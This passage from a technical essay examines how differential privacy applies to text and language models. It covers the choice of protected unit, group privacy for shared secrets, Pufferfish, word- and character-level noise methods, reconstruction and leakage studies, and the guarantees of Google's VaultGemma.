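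If 300 journalists all write about the investigation and each has ε = 1, their combined ε is 300, which is a worthless guarantee. At ε = 0.01 each, which is far stricter than the usual standard for strong protection, the combined ε is 3, and a 10% suspicion about the investigation could still rise to 69%. To give the whole group the protection that a single user gets at ε = 1, the curator would need an ε of about 0.003 for each journalist and would have to know in advance that the group has 300 members.

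Removing duplicates before training wouldn't solve the problem. Three hundred journalists who discuss one topic for a year write thousands of messages that aren't copies or near copies of each other. A model could learn a suspect's name from all the messages together, even if no two sentences matched.

Ponomareva and colleagues add a more recent case, in which many people give a chatbot the same confidential document as background for their questions. If a company trains on those conversations, each user's copy is in a different unit, so user-level DP protects the document hardly better than example-level DP, whose unit is a single training example. They say user-level DP is much stronger when secrets stay with one user, as in a search history, but loses this advantage as secrets spread to more users.

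Group protection has to weaken as groups grow if a model is to learn what many people write, such as how a company's employees word an invoice. But the company's credit card number may appear in just as many employees' emails. A guarantee based on how many units contain a piece of text cannot hide the card number without also hiding the invoice wording. The two differ in whom the writers expected to read them, which the definition of DP does not take into account. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, because it would hold even if software could find every paraphrase.

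### Similar worries in other work

Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed the literature and interviewed two academics and two people from industry. They found it hard to apply the notions of an individual and of neighbouring datasets to text. A dataset could be a collection of documents, each tied to a person, or a single document made up of words, and the two choices give very different guarantees. They also ask "at what point is text truly private?", and suspect that the answer depends on context and culture.

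That worry about context is their own, and the interviewees' concerns were more varied. The head of a privacy start-up wanted researchers to better understand what language reveals about its writer. A manager at a large technology company objected to firms that set ε at 2 and then renew the allowance every four days, because adding up a year of renewals gives a total of about 180. A doctoral student was more positive, saying that the mathematical guarantee had made privacy easier to work with. Four people are too few to represent the field, but their remarks suggest that the choice of unit was only one of several open problems.

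Later in 2022, Datta, Nissani and colleagues called the meaning of privacy for a language model "ill-defined" in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*. They quote the standard that Brown and colleagues set, so they are endorsing that work more than adding a separate finding. Ganesh and colleagues reach a similar view about chatbot prompts, because the noise needed to protect a whole conversation ruins the answer, while protecting a single word usually fails when the rest of the prompt reveals the secret. Sadia and colleagues also see no obvious unit in free text, and propose converting the text into a database first so that the guarantee can apply to rows.

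### Language, or social life in general?

Much of this argument also applies to data without words. A group photo shows everyone in it, and an uploaded contact list exposes people who never agreed to the upload. Hussain and colleagues use the term "interdependent privacy" for cases where one person's privacy depends on what others share. Their best-known example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company collected Facebook data about people who took a survey and about their friends. Genomes are a stronger case, because a person who publishes one reveals something about relatives who may not know it was published.

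The claims that other people hold one's secrets and that a widely shared secret can still be sensitive are therefore about social life. Location records from 300 phones could expose a confidential meeting, just as 300 journalists' emails could expose an investigation. The claim that nobody can mark out all the traces of a secret has more to do with language. A curator can at least count the people a contact list exposes, because each entry has a name and a number. Bob's question about custody has no such entry for Alice, so a curator would have to understand the question to know that it involves her.

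## Does the definition fail for text, or does its guarantee mean less?

When Brown and colleagues object that secrets in text have no clear boundaries, readers could take them to mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence:

- Nobody can state DP for text.
- Curators can state DP for text in many versions, but no version matches what people mean by privacy.
- Some version might match, but nobody could carry it out, or a model trained under it would be useless.

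DP can be stated for text. The definition requires a rule for which datasets are neighbours, and any rule will do. A curator could decide that two email collections are neighbours if they differ in one message, in everything one account sent, or even in the emails from a single Tuesday, though that last rule would be pointless. Under each rule the inequality has an exact meaning, and a mathematician can check whether a training method satisfies it. Habernal allows a record to be a number, a text document or "any arbitrary object".

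ADePT, the Amazon system that rewrote people's utterances, failed because it added too little noise, not because the definition fails for text. It treated any two possible utterances as neighbours, which is a valid rule. One of its datasets consisted of flight requests of at most 46 tokens, with a vocabulary of 941 words. Habernal calculates that this allows about 6 × 10^136 possible utterances, and a correct guarantee would have made all of them hard to tell apart. To fix the noise, Habernal suggests either clipping with the same measure of length as the noise calculation or adding enough noise for an utterance's true influence. Either repair would probably make the rewritten text less useful, but the guarantee would hold.

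If a curator treated the whole collection as one unit, then at a small ε the model could not reveal any secret in the collection, however many people had written about it, but it would also be almost the same as a model trained on nothing. Brown and colleagues would ideally like something in between, which they call "secret-level" DP: removing every trace of any one secret, such as Alice's divorce, should barely change the model. But the curator would then have to know the boundaries of every secret, and much of DP's appeal is that it spares curators this task. Brown and colleagues therefore hold that the units in use do not match privacy, and that the unit that would match is out of reach. Their argument against the units in use resembles an older one about tables and networks.

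### Correlated records

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala criticised popular claims about DP. In one of their examples, somebody joins a social network and links to her friends, and some of those friends meet through her and link to each other. Deleting her record and all her links leaves the links between her friends, so the remaining data differ from the data that would exist if she had never joined. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that protecting her means hiding the evidence that she took part in the process that produced the data, and that this evidence can be in many records besides her own.

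Suppose a curator publishes the number of links between the members of two clubs, adding enough noise to give each link ε = 0.1. If the newcomer's arrival would have led to 30 of these links, the group privacy rule gives a combined ε of 3. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that she joined could then raise that estimate to as much as 69%, even though the guarantee for each link is very strong.

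The title refers to a theorem about any mechanism whose output is useful enough to distinguish reliably between some pair of datasets. If the first dataset arises only when a certain woman has cancer, and the second only when she doesn't, anyone who knows this can infer her diagnosis from the output. A curator who wants to promise that the output reveals little about her must therefore assume that the data did not arise in such a way. This example is artificial, but weaker connections between records are common.

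*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical table during an outbreak. Deleting one patient's row does not remove the risk to that patient, because the rows of infected relatives still give strong clues. One contagious person could have affected every row, so only the empty table would be safe, and a release that had to look the same as one from an empty table would be useless.

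Such attacks also work on real data. Mittal's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* describes one on Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations. The attackers used a user's friendships to infer that user's location from differentially private answers.

Text has the same problem. Bob asked about custody because of what Alice told him, just as the links between the friends exist because of the newcomer.

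### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's answer was a framework called Pufferfish, which makes a designer write down what DP leaves open. The designer lists the potential secrets, which are statements such as "Bob has cancer", and then the pairs of secrets that an adversary should not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer". Finally, the designer describes the ways in which the data could plausibly have arisen, as a set Θ of probability distributions over whole datasets. A mechanism M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair (s₁, s₂), every distribution θ in Θ and every output ω,

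Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ].

The formula resembles the one for DP, but the dataset is now random as well as the mechanism. If Bob's cancer makes his sister's more likely, θ can include this correlation, and the inequality then limits what the output reveals about Bob through her record. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output raises the odds of s₁ against s₂ by a factor of at most e^ε for any adversary whose beliefs match a distribution in Θ.

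The list of secrets can come from someone who knows the data but not the mathematics. For this reason, *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) considers Pufferfish for messages inside organisations. A company's lawyer could name a pending merger as a secret without deciding whose data it is. The lawyer would also need a believable description of how employees write about mergers, which is much harder to supply.

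Pufferfish has turned out to be difficult to use. *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016) named a lack of suitable mechanisms as the main challenge. Bai and colleagues describe a more serious problem, which is that protection can vanish when a curator publishes twice. Their example works like this if the only listed secret is whether a company plans a merger:

1. The curator holds a real folder of emails and invents a plausible second folder in which the answer is the opposite.
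2. The curator publishes both folders, always putting the one with the merger first.
3. A reader sees one folder with a merger and one without, and cannot tell which is real. The odds on a merger have not moved, so ε = 0.
4. The curator does the same again. The real folder appears in the same place, but the invented one is probably different, so the reader can now identify the real folder and read all of it.

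Bai and colleagues accept that this mechanism is pathological, but Pufferfish does not rule it out, whereas under DP two releases with ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. They prove that the ε values of Pufferfish mechanisms can add up in this way only if the mechanisms also satisfy inequalities like those of DP. They then show how to build such mechanisms for tables by taking a DP mechanism that protects each entry and adjusting its ε for how strongly the entries influence each other. A curator who wants the Pufferfish guarantee therefore still has to use DP, and text has no obvious entries for a DP mechanism to protect.

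### What taking part changes

Defenders of DP reply that its critics want a different guarantee. Frank McSherry, one of the four people who introduced DP, argued in comments under Mittal's post that DP guarantees a person's participation will not cause a disclosure. He adds that nobody can guarantee a secret will stay hidden, because other people may already know enough to work it out, and a curator cannot control the rest of the person's life. Mittal wants the secret protected even when its subject can no longer keep it by withholding data. McSherry calls this worth studying but doubts that it still counts as privacy.

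Mittal and McSherry disagree most clearly about genomes. Mittal observes that removing a person's genome from a database may not protect it if a close relative's is there. McSherry agrees, but asks whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution, and says that in a real sense people's genetic information is not their own secret. McSherry distinguishes between data *from* a person, which DP conceals, and data *about* a person, which it may not. Mittal replies that for social, communication and genetic data, withholding one's own data usually isn't enough, so systems designers who apply DP without checking for this may give users less privacy than those users expect.

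Kasiviswanathan and Smith state the defenders' guarantee mathematically. Their adversary can start with any beliefs about the database, including beliefs about how people's records are connected. They compare what the adversary concludes from an output of the real data with what the adversary would conclude from the same output if the curator had replaced one person's data with a fixed default. They prove that, under DP with δ = 0, the probabilities the adversary assigns to any claim in the two cases differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Suppose ε = 0.1 and the adversary ends up 60% sure that Alice is getting a divorce. Without Alice's data, the same output would have left the adversary between about 51% and 67% sure.

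The adversary may have been only 10% sure beforehand. Kasiviswanathan and Smith limit how much one person's data can change the adversary's conclusion, whereas Pufferfish limits how far the conclusion can move from the adversary's starting belief. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare conclusions with and without the person's data because Dwork and Naor had shown that no useful release can limit the movement from every starting belief.

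Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the dispute to a confusion between correlation and causation. They imagine that Ada and her son Byron join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the published result through her own answer and, because Byron inherits some of them, through his. Changing her genes could therefore change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(2ε). But if a scientist overwrote only Ada's answer in the database, Byron's would stay the same, and the probability would change by a factor of at most e^ε. Observing Ada's answer is different from overwriting it, because her answer tells an analyst something about Byron's.

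Overwriting a value is an intervention, as in a randomised experiment. Tschantz and colleagues prove that DP is equivalent to a limit, with the same ε, on the effect of intervening on one data point, however the data points are related. Under DP, one data point has little effect on the output, but the output may still be strongly associated with what that data point contains.

The example also shows that an adversary who knows less can learn more. Someone who already knows everyone else's answers, including Byron's, can learn about Ada only through her own answer. Someone who knows neither Ada's answer nor Byron's, but knows that mother and son always have the same status, can learn from both. At ε = 1, the first adversary's 10% suspicion about Ada could rise to 23% and the second's to 45%. The 23% ceiling therefore does not automatically hold for adversaries who don't know all the other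 records.

### Does DP assume that records are independent?

The DP theorem does not require records to be independent, so one person's record may give information about another's. If a training method satisfies the inequality, it does so for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including datasets full of copies and family members. Many papers nonetheless say that DP works only if records are independent. Mittal's post makes the same claim, and Tschantz and colleagues found it in several other papers. McSherry's comment on the claim was "This isn't true". Independence does matter when someone takes ε as a limit on how much an adversary can learn about a person.

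Pufferfish can express DP in two ways, and only one assumes independent records. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the version in which each secret specifies the whole database and the secret pairs are neighbouring databases. Once the whole database is fixed, no other records remain to be correlated, so Θ can contain any distribution. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's version, the secrets are facts about one person's record, and DP is equivalent to Pufferfish with a Θ that contains only distributions with independent records. The independence assumption comes from choosing to protect facts about a person against adversaries who don't know the rest of the data.

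When a customer gives his name and a customer-service agent repeats it, protecting each sentence during training still ensures that replacing the customer's sentence changes the probabilities by no more than ε and δ allow. This guarantee doesn't protect the name, because it appears in two sentences. Work on text sometimes blurs this distinction. Vu and colleagues show such a conversation, in which the customer is named Immo Hande-Hornig, and write that the repetition violates independence and so breaks the guarantee for each sentence.

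They make the whole conversation the unit, which works here because both mentions of the name are then in one unit. The units still aren't independent, since the same customer may call again next week. They also explain why a curator can't simply rely on group privacy to extend a guarantee from sentences to conversations. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million per sentence, the δ for a group passes 1 at 13 sentences, and the guarantee then rules out nothing. The conversations in their customer-service dataset average about 38 sentences.

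### Testing the reply on text

The defenders' reply works well for someone who chose to contribute and whose secret appears only in her own words, such as a woman who searched online for a divorce lawyer and told nobody.

In conversations, it is less clear what taking part means. In the survey, Ada's answer only goes into the computation, but a message also prompts replies, and people forward it. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to let a company train on messages she has already sent. Her friends' replies exist whatever she decides, so her decision has an effect of at most ε. Now suppose she is deciding whether to write about her divorce at all on a service that trains on everything. If she doesn't, four friends may never write about it either, so her decision may affect five people's units rather than one. If she does, her news can reach the model through her friends' messages as well as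 her own, just as Ada's genes reach the survey result by two routes.

Brown and colleagues consider a chat service that lets users mark individual messages as acceptable for training. Alice could hold back every message about the divorce, but Bob could still mark his as acceptable. They conclude that everyone who knows a secret would have to agree to release it, so no single user can give proper consent. McSherry's guarantee concerns a decision that one person can make alone, and there may be no such decision about a shared secret.

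It offers least to someone who is only written about. The Enron employee's wife, whose social security number her spouse emailed to a colleague, wrote nothing, so withholding her data would leave the collection exactly as it was. Her participation does her no harm because she did not participate. What protection she has comes from other people's guarantees. If a model is trained with ε = 1 for each user, these are the combined values for four people's secrets:

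| Whose secret | Who wrote about it | What withholding her own text removes | Combined ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with a private search history | She did | Everything | 1 |
| Alice | She and Bob did | Her messages, but not his | 2 |
| The Enron employee's wife | Her spouse did, and perhaps a colleague who quoted the email | Nothing | 1 or 2 |
| A woman discussed in a whisper network | 100 members did | Nothing | 100 |

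The wife may be as well protected as the woman with the search history, although she had no say in it. But she can't find out how many people copied her number or lower that total. The woman in the last row has no meaningful protection, and she couldn't have changed that by withholding anything.

McSherry defends leaving such people out with the example of the smoking study, which is persuasive about general findings. The example doesn't justify leaving specific facts unprotected, such as a social security number in somebody else's email. That number is also information about a person rather than from her, but a model can learn to write business emails without it. McSherry comes close to this distinction when suggesting that a better abstract for Mittal's paper would say that DP may fail to prevent people from learning "overly specific information about the participants".

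The question about relatives' genomes is harder to dismiss. The wife has a strong claim to keep her number out of the model, since her spouse sent it only to arrange insurance. Someone accused of harassment in a whisper network has a weaker claim against the people warning each other. In the table the wife is much better protected, but only because fewer people wrote about her.

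## Can the protected unit be a piece of text?

To promise protection for each user, a curator must know which user wrote which text. Web pages seldom include that information, and someone who types a question into a company's chatbot may not want the company to act as curator. Many researchers have therefore protected units that software can identify without knowing who wrote the text or whom it concerns, such as a character, a word, a sentence, a document, or a stretch of fixed length. But one secret may be spread across many of these units, and by the group privacy rule its guarantee is then weaker than the guarantee for a single unit.

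### Replacing words one at a time

Word-level methods randomise the text before an analyst or an outside company sees it. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, described an early method that many later ones modify. It handles each word separately:

1. Look up the word's embedding, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space of, for example, 50 or 300 dimensions. Words that people use in similar ways have points close together.
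2. Move the point in a random direction by a random distance. The average distance is *n*/ε, where *n* is the number of dimensions.
3. Output the word whose point is nearest to the new position. This may be the original word.

With light noise, "hockey" might stay unchanged or become "nhl". With more noise, it might become "lacrosse" or "football", and with still more, "futsal" or "stadiumarena".

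Ordinary DP would be too strict for this purpose. In the coin survey, each person randomises their own answer, so nobody has to trust a curator. Researchers call this local DP, and it treats any two possible inputs as neighbours. Applied to words, it requires every word to have a fair chance of turning into every other word. Klymenko and colleagues call it very conservative to treat any two documents as neighbours. With the 319,000-word vocabulary that Feyisetan and colleagues analysed, a local DP method could leave a word unchanged only about once in 16,000 attempts at ε = 3, and only about 6% of the time at ε = 10.

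They adopted a looser definition that other researchers had developed for location data. A phone that reports a position a few streets away is still useful for finding a restaurant, but one that reports a random place on the planet is not. For any two words x and x′ and any output y, the method M satisfies

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two words' points. The fixed ε of ordinary DP has become ε times a distance, so the method hides a word well among its close neighbours and badly among distant words. Suppose "divorce" lies at distance 2 from "separation" and distance 8 from "lamp". At ε = 1, someone who sees the output can raise the odds of "divorce" against "separation" by a factor of at most 7.4, but the odds of "divorce" against "lamp" by a factor of up to 2,981.

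The proof uses the noise's probability density, which falls off as e^(−ε·r) with the distance r from the starting point. The distances from any position to the points of x and x′ differ by at most d(x, x′), so the two densities there differ by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)). The same bound holds after summing the densities over all positions that lead to the output y. For a text of several words, the factors multiply, so the exponent becomes ε times the sum of the word-by-word distances.

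Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge that the output "still releases information about the neighborhood where the original word was". They mainly wanted to stop people from recognising a searcher by unusual word choices, and a near-synonym is enough for that. A near-synonym would do little to protect Alice, because a message that she is getting a "separation" reveals nearly as much as the original.

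They also do not claim to provide classical DP, and they warn that their ε is not comparable with the usual one. The average movement is *n*/ε, where *n* is the number of dimensions, so a 300-dimensional embedding needs six times the ε of a 50-dimensional one to move a word equally far. They suggest choosing ε by simulation instead, and ran each word through the method 1,000 times to count how many different words came out and how often the original came back. In a 50-dimensional space at ε = 5, every word produced at least 300 different outputs. No word came back unchanged more than 500 times, so a reader of the output might see the original up to half the time for the worst-protected words.

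### From one word to a whole text

Feyisetan and colleagues' theory assumes that each user contributes a single word. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) examines the use of such methods on whole texts. If each word has a guarantee of ε and the method treats words independently, the probabilities multiply, so a text of *n* words has a guarantee of *n*ε.

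The distance-scaled definition makes this growth easy to miss, because the distance grows while ε stays the same. Mattern and colleagues compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", and then "Today I feel great and will get a coffee" with "I feel great and will get a coffee today". In each pair, the only clue to the author is where "today" goes. But the method compares the sentences position by position, so the longer pair is likely to be further apart and so to get a weaker guarantee at the same ε.

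A word-level method also reveals a text's length, because its output has as many words as its input. A ten-word output is certain if the original had ten words and impossible if it had eleven, and no finite ε allows that difference. Designers therefore promise protection only among texts of equal length.

The output is also hard to read. Mattern and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly chosen words through the method. At ε = 8, the replacement was a different part of speech for 17.3% of them, which probably means a grammatical error about every six words. At ε = 10, this fell to 7.8%.

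They then tested whether the method hides who wrote a text. They took film reviews by ten prolific users of IMDb and trained one classifier to name the author and another to tell whether the review was favourable. Both trained on altered reviews, since a serious attacker would know the method and could imitate it. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect prediction:

| Version of the reviews | Naming the author | Judging the opinion |
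|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Words replaced, ε = 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Words replaced, ε = 8 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Words replaced, ε = 6 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrased by a language model, strongest noise | 0.62 | 0.40 |

At ε = 6 the reviews had lost most of their usefulness, but the classifier could still often identify the author. Replacing words one by one doesn't change their number or order, so a person's habit of writing long sentences remains visible. An attacker trained only on the original reviews did much worse, scoring 0.28 at ε = 10, so testing against that attacker alone would have made the method look far safer.

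The last row shows a method from Mattern and colleagues, in which the language model GPT-2 rewrites each review and chooses every word with some randomness. This hides the author about as well as word replacement at ε = 6 and preserves more of the opinion. The sampling satisfies DP with a fixed ε for each word, so the total ε still grows with the length of the paraphrase.

### Reading through the noise

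Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, calculated these totals for real collections. At ε = 1 per word, the total for a text of average length was 77 for Enron emails, 208 for Yelp reviews and 304 for posts on a mental health forum. The highest setting for one method they tested was ε = 20 per word, which gives an average forum post a total of 6,098. To compare methods fairly, they fixed one total for each collection and divided it by the number of words in the text, so a long post got heavy noise and a short one very little.

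None of these totals limits what a reader may infer from the whole text. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested how much a language model could recover in practice. Their attacker knows the method and its ε, randomises three similar texts, and shows the model each altered text with its original. The attacker then gives the model the altered target text and asks for the original.

SanText, a word-level method, was applied to Yelp reviews at ε = 1 for each word. The average similarity in meaning between its output and the original reviews was 0.42, where 1 means identical. After OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote the output, the similarity rose to 0.62. For the forum posts, it rose from 0.45 to 0.68. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini and would probably recover more. The attack doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, because ε = 208 guarantees almost no privacy.

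The rewriting sometimes made it harder to identify the author. An attacker who had trained on similarly altered reviews picked the right author out of ten for 83% of the randomised reviews, but for only 69% of those that GPT-4o mini had rewritten. Rewriting by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered that attacker's success to 79%, but raised the success of an attacker who had trained on the original reviews from 43% to 58%. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend that curators do this rewriting themselves before releasing a text. This cannot weaken the formal guarantee, since the rewriting model receives only the randomised version. But it removes traces of the writer's style while restoring the subject matter, so it helps a reviewer who wants to stay anonymous more than a writer whose text contains a secret.

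Dividing the budget differently within a text does not seem to remove the difficulty. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, a 2026 paper on how to split a text into pieces and share ε among them, includes a sample output in which a customer praises a company because there was no need to "sit on hold or go through a complicated automated system". In another version of the same review, the corresponding words are "sunday april on engineering manager or feel free through a struggling amount". The first version shows any reader, including an honest analyst, exactly what pleased the customer, while the second reveals almost nothing about the phone call.

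### Characters in a prompt

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, go down to a smaller unit and turn the reader's ability to see through noise into part of the design. Their method runs on the user's own computer, for instance in a browser, and randomises a prompt before it reaches the chatbot. Apart from the space, there are 94 printable characters on an English keyboard. The method keeps each character with probability

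e^ε / (93 + e^ε)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 at random. The chatbot then has to repair the text before it carries out the task.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues expected a model to repair ordinary words, because the surrounding text narrows down what they could be, but not names and record numbers. GPT-4o mini read "cbrr/MpondenXe" as "correspondence". If a garbled name could be Cherry, Charly or Sherry, the rest of the sentence seldom settles which. They tested this on 1,304 medical records, where "sensitive" words were names, places, contact details and record numbers:

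| ε for each character | Chance that a character survives | Total ε for a six-letter word | Ordinary words recovered | Sensitive words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 24 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 61% | 30 | 43% | 6% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 33 | 70% | 18% |
| 6 | 81% | 36 | 83% | 34% |
| 7 | 92% | 42 | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 60 | 97% | 91% |

They recommend about 5.5 for GPT-4o mini. At that setting, summaries of the garbled records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The model recovered sensitive words only about as often as the random process would have left a meaningless string of the same length intact. The summaries also kept more of their quality than those produced with the word-level method of Feyisetan and colleagues at a similar level of protection.

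As with words, the ε values of the characters add up, and a total of 33 for a short name is no protection against someone who already has a few candidates. An attacker with a list of the hospital's patients would only need to find the name that matches the garbled one in about four of six letters. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge this risk but set it aside as a different kind of attack. They also advise users to choose ε by testing against a strong model, which matters because the two models they used, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are small and old.

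A more basic limit is the kind of information the method protects. Kifer and Machanavajjhala had warned that DP gives weak protection when pieces of data are strongly related. Batan Arachchige and colleagues welcome this because the letters of a common word are strongly related, and they want the chatbot to recover common words, which they suppose are rarely sensitive. That is reasonable for "please" or "correspondence", but "divorce" and "chemotherapy" are common words too, and a sentence about custody or a hospital ward makes them easier to guess. The researchers found that a word's frequency did not explain whether the chatbot recovered it, and concluded that the constraints of the surrounding text did. The method may therefore hide the patient's name well and the diagnosis badly. That is useful if nobody else can tell whose prompt it is, but less so if the user is logged in.

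### Training on sentences

A company that trains its own model can leave the text unchanged and use DP-SGD, a training method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise. The protected unit is then one training example, and the company decides how long an example is.

In a study from the time when sentences were a common choice, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, measured how many personal details such models give away. They took versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained on public text and trained them further on three private-style collections, with and without DP at ε = 8 for each sentence. They then had each model write about four million tokens of text from an empty prompt and used software to find names, addresses and other personal details in it. They ignored any detail that the public version of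 GPT-2 also produced. For the largest model in this comparison, GPT-2 Large, the results were:

| Collection | Share of its personal details extracted, no DP | Same, with DP | Share of generated details that were real, no DP | Same, with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 29.6% | 2.9% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Reviews of healthcare providers | 13.6% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

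DP cut the leakage of details from the court cases to about an eighth, but from the healthcare reviews only to about half. It also made an attacker less sure that a detail in the output came from the training data. About 30% of the details in the court-case model's output did so without DP, and about 3% with it. Without DP, larger models leaked more of the court-case details, but with DP the share leaked stayed near 3% for every model size.

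Most of this benefit goes beyond the mathematical guarantee. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows a 10% suspicion about one sentence to rise to 99.7%. Lukas and colleagues also set δ to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, though practitioners normally keep it below that.

Details leaked roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the training text. At every frequency, models trained with DP leaked about a tenth as much as models trained without it. Lukas and colleagues explain the remaining leakage with much the same distinction that McSherry drew, that DP can hide who contributed a text without hiding whom it is about. They add that hiding the contributor is often a reasonable stand-in for hiding the subject, because people don't usually share sensitive facts widely. This is true of many secrets, but not of those that a whole office is discussing.

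### Sentences or whole documents

One response is to enlarge the unit until it contains the repetitions. Vu and colleagues tried this with translation models trained on three collections, first with a sentence as the unit and then with a whole conversation or speech. The customer-service collection, in which agents repeat the customers' names, had 13,380 training sentences but only 355 conversations.

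With so few units, DP-SGD must draw each one more often and therefore needs more noise to reach the same ε, which made the translations worse. At ε = 10, the sentence-level model scored about 35 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while the document-level models scored low even after extra training on public translations. Even with about 144,000 documents from the European Parliament's proceedings, document-level training with DP failed when the model had no such extra training.

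To measure leakage, Vu and colleagues imagined an attacker who guesses that a sentence was in the training data if the model predicts its translation unusually well. When models were trained on the customer-service data without DP, this attacker's advantage over chance was half as large against the document-level models as against the sentence-level one. They also counted the personal details in the sentences that the attacker correctly identified. For the sentence-level model, those sentences contained about 80% of the details without DP and 40% at ε = 10. For the document-level models, they contained under 25% without DP and none with it.

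The 40% is less serious than it looks, because an attacker who flipped a coin for each sentence would correctly identify about half of the training sentences, along with about half of the details. Vu and colleagues expected a private model to stay below 50%. The zero arose because the document-level models had learned too little for any sentence to be recognizable as training data. Without DP, on a collection of invented business dialogues, a document-level model with extra public training leaked about as many details as the sentence-level model. The experiment clearly shows that larger units reduce performance, and by how much, but it is weaker evidence of how much they protect.

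### VaultGemma

Google tried a unit of fixed length on a much larger scale with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it released in September 2025. Google trained the model with DP from the start, and at its release it was the largest openly available model trained this way. Most earlier projects, including those of Lukas and Vu, added DP only at a later stage, which does not protect people in the public text used earlier in training.

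*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one has a blank where the other has a sequence. For anyone whose data lie in a single sequence, this is a strong guarantee by the standards of language models. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the sequence was in the training data, seeing the model can raise that to at most 45%, ignoring δ, which is about one in nine billion.

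Sequences do not always match documents, however. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific articles. To use its chips efficiently, Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together into one. A short forum post may therefore share a sequence with strangers' texts, which does not harm its writer. But a memoir of 5,000 tokens takes up at least five sequences, and if each mentions the same illness, the privacy guarantee applies to each sequence separately.

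Google also repeated some documents on purpose, sampling its sources according to how highly it rated them. A document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. Sinha and colleagues note that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. The illness in the memoir could therefore be in 35 units, even if the memoir appears only once on the web.

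Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model will in general be able to provide it. "Essentially" overstates the protection at ε = 2, which lets the probability of an answer rise by a factor of 7.4. The second point is a frank admission of the guarantee's limits, and it matches what Brown and colleagues had argued three years earlier.

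Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the finished model had memorised its training data. They picked about a million samples, spread evenly over the data's sources, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as a match if it differed by no more than 10%. They detected no memorisation, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models, which Google had trained without DP, had memorised a detectable share.

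The protection made the model less capable. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, a model of the same size without DP, and with OpenAI's older and slightly larger GPT-2:

| Test (scores out of 100) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
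| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna judge that private training in 2025 produced models about as good as those ordinary training had produced five years earlier. It also took an unusual amount of computing for so small a model. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the gradients however many examples are in it, so the noise is proportionally smaller in a larger batch. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and Google ran 100,000 training steps on 2,048 chips. For a given budget, Sinha and McKenna advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without DP.

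### What happens to repeated text

The group privacy formula shows how quickly VaultGemma's guarantee fades for a passage that is in several sequences. Each extra copy adds 2 to ε and multiplies δ by more than e² ≈ 7.4, from about 15 for the second copy down to about 8 for the twelfth:

| Copies | ε | δ | Highest a 10% suspicion can rise, leaving δ aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 45% |
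| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 86% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.96% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.999% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.59 | Almost 100% |
| 12 | 24 | 4.7 | No limit |

With twelve or more copies, δ exceeds 1 and the formula guarantees no protection. In practice it stops being useful at about five copies, where δ is still tiny but ε is 10.

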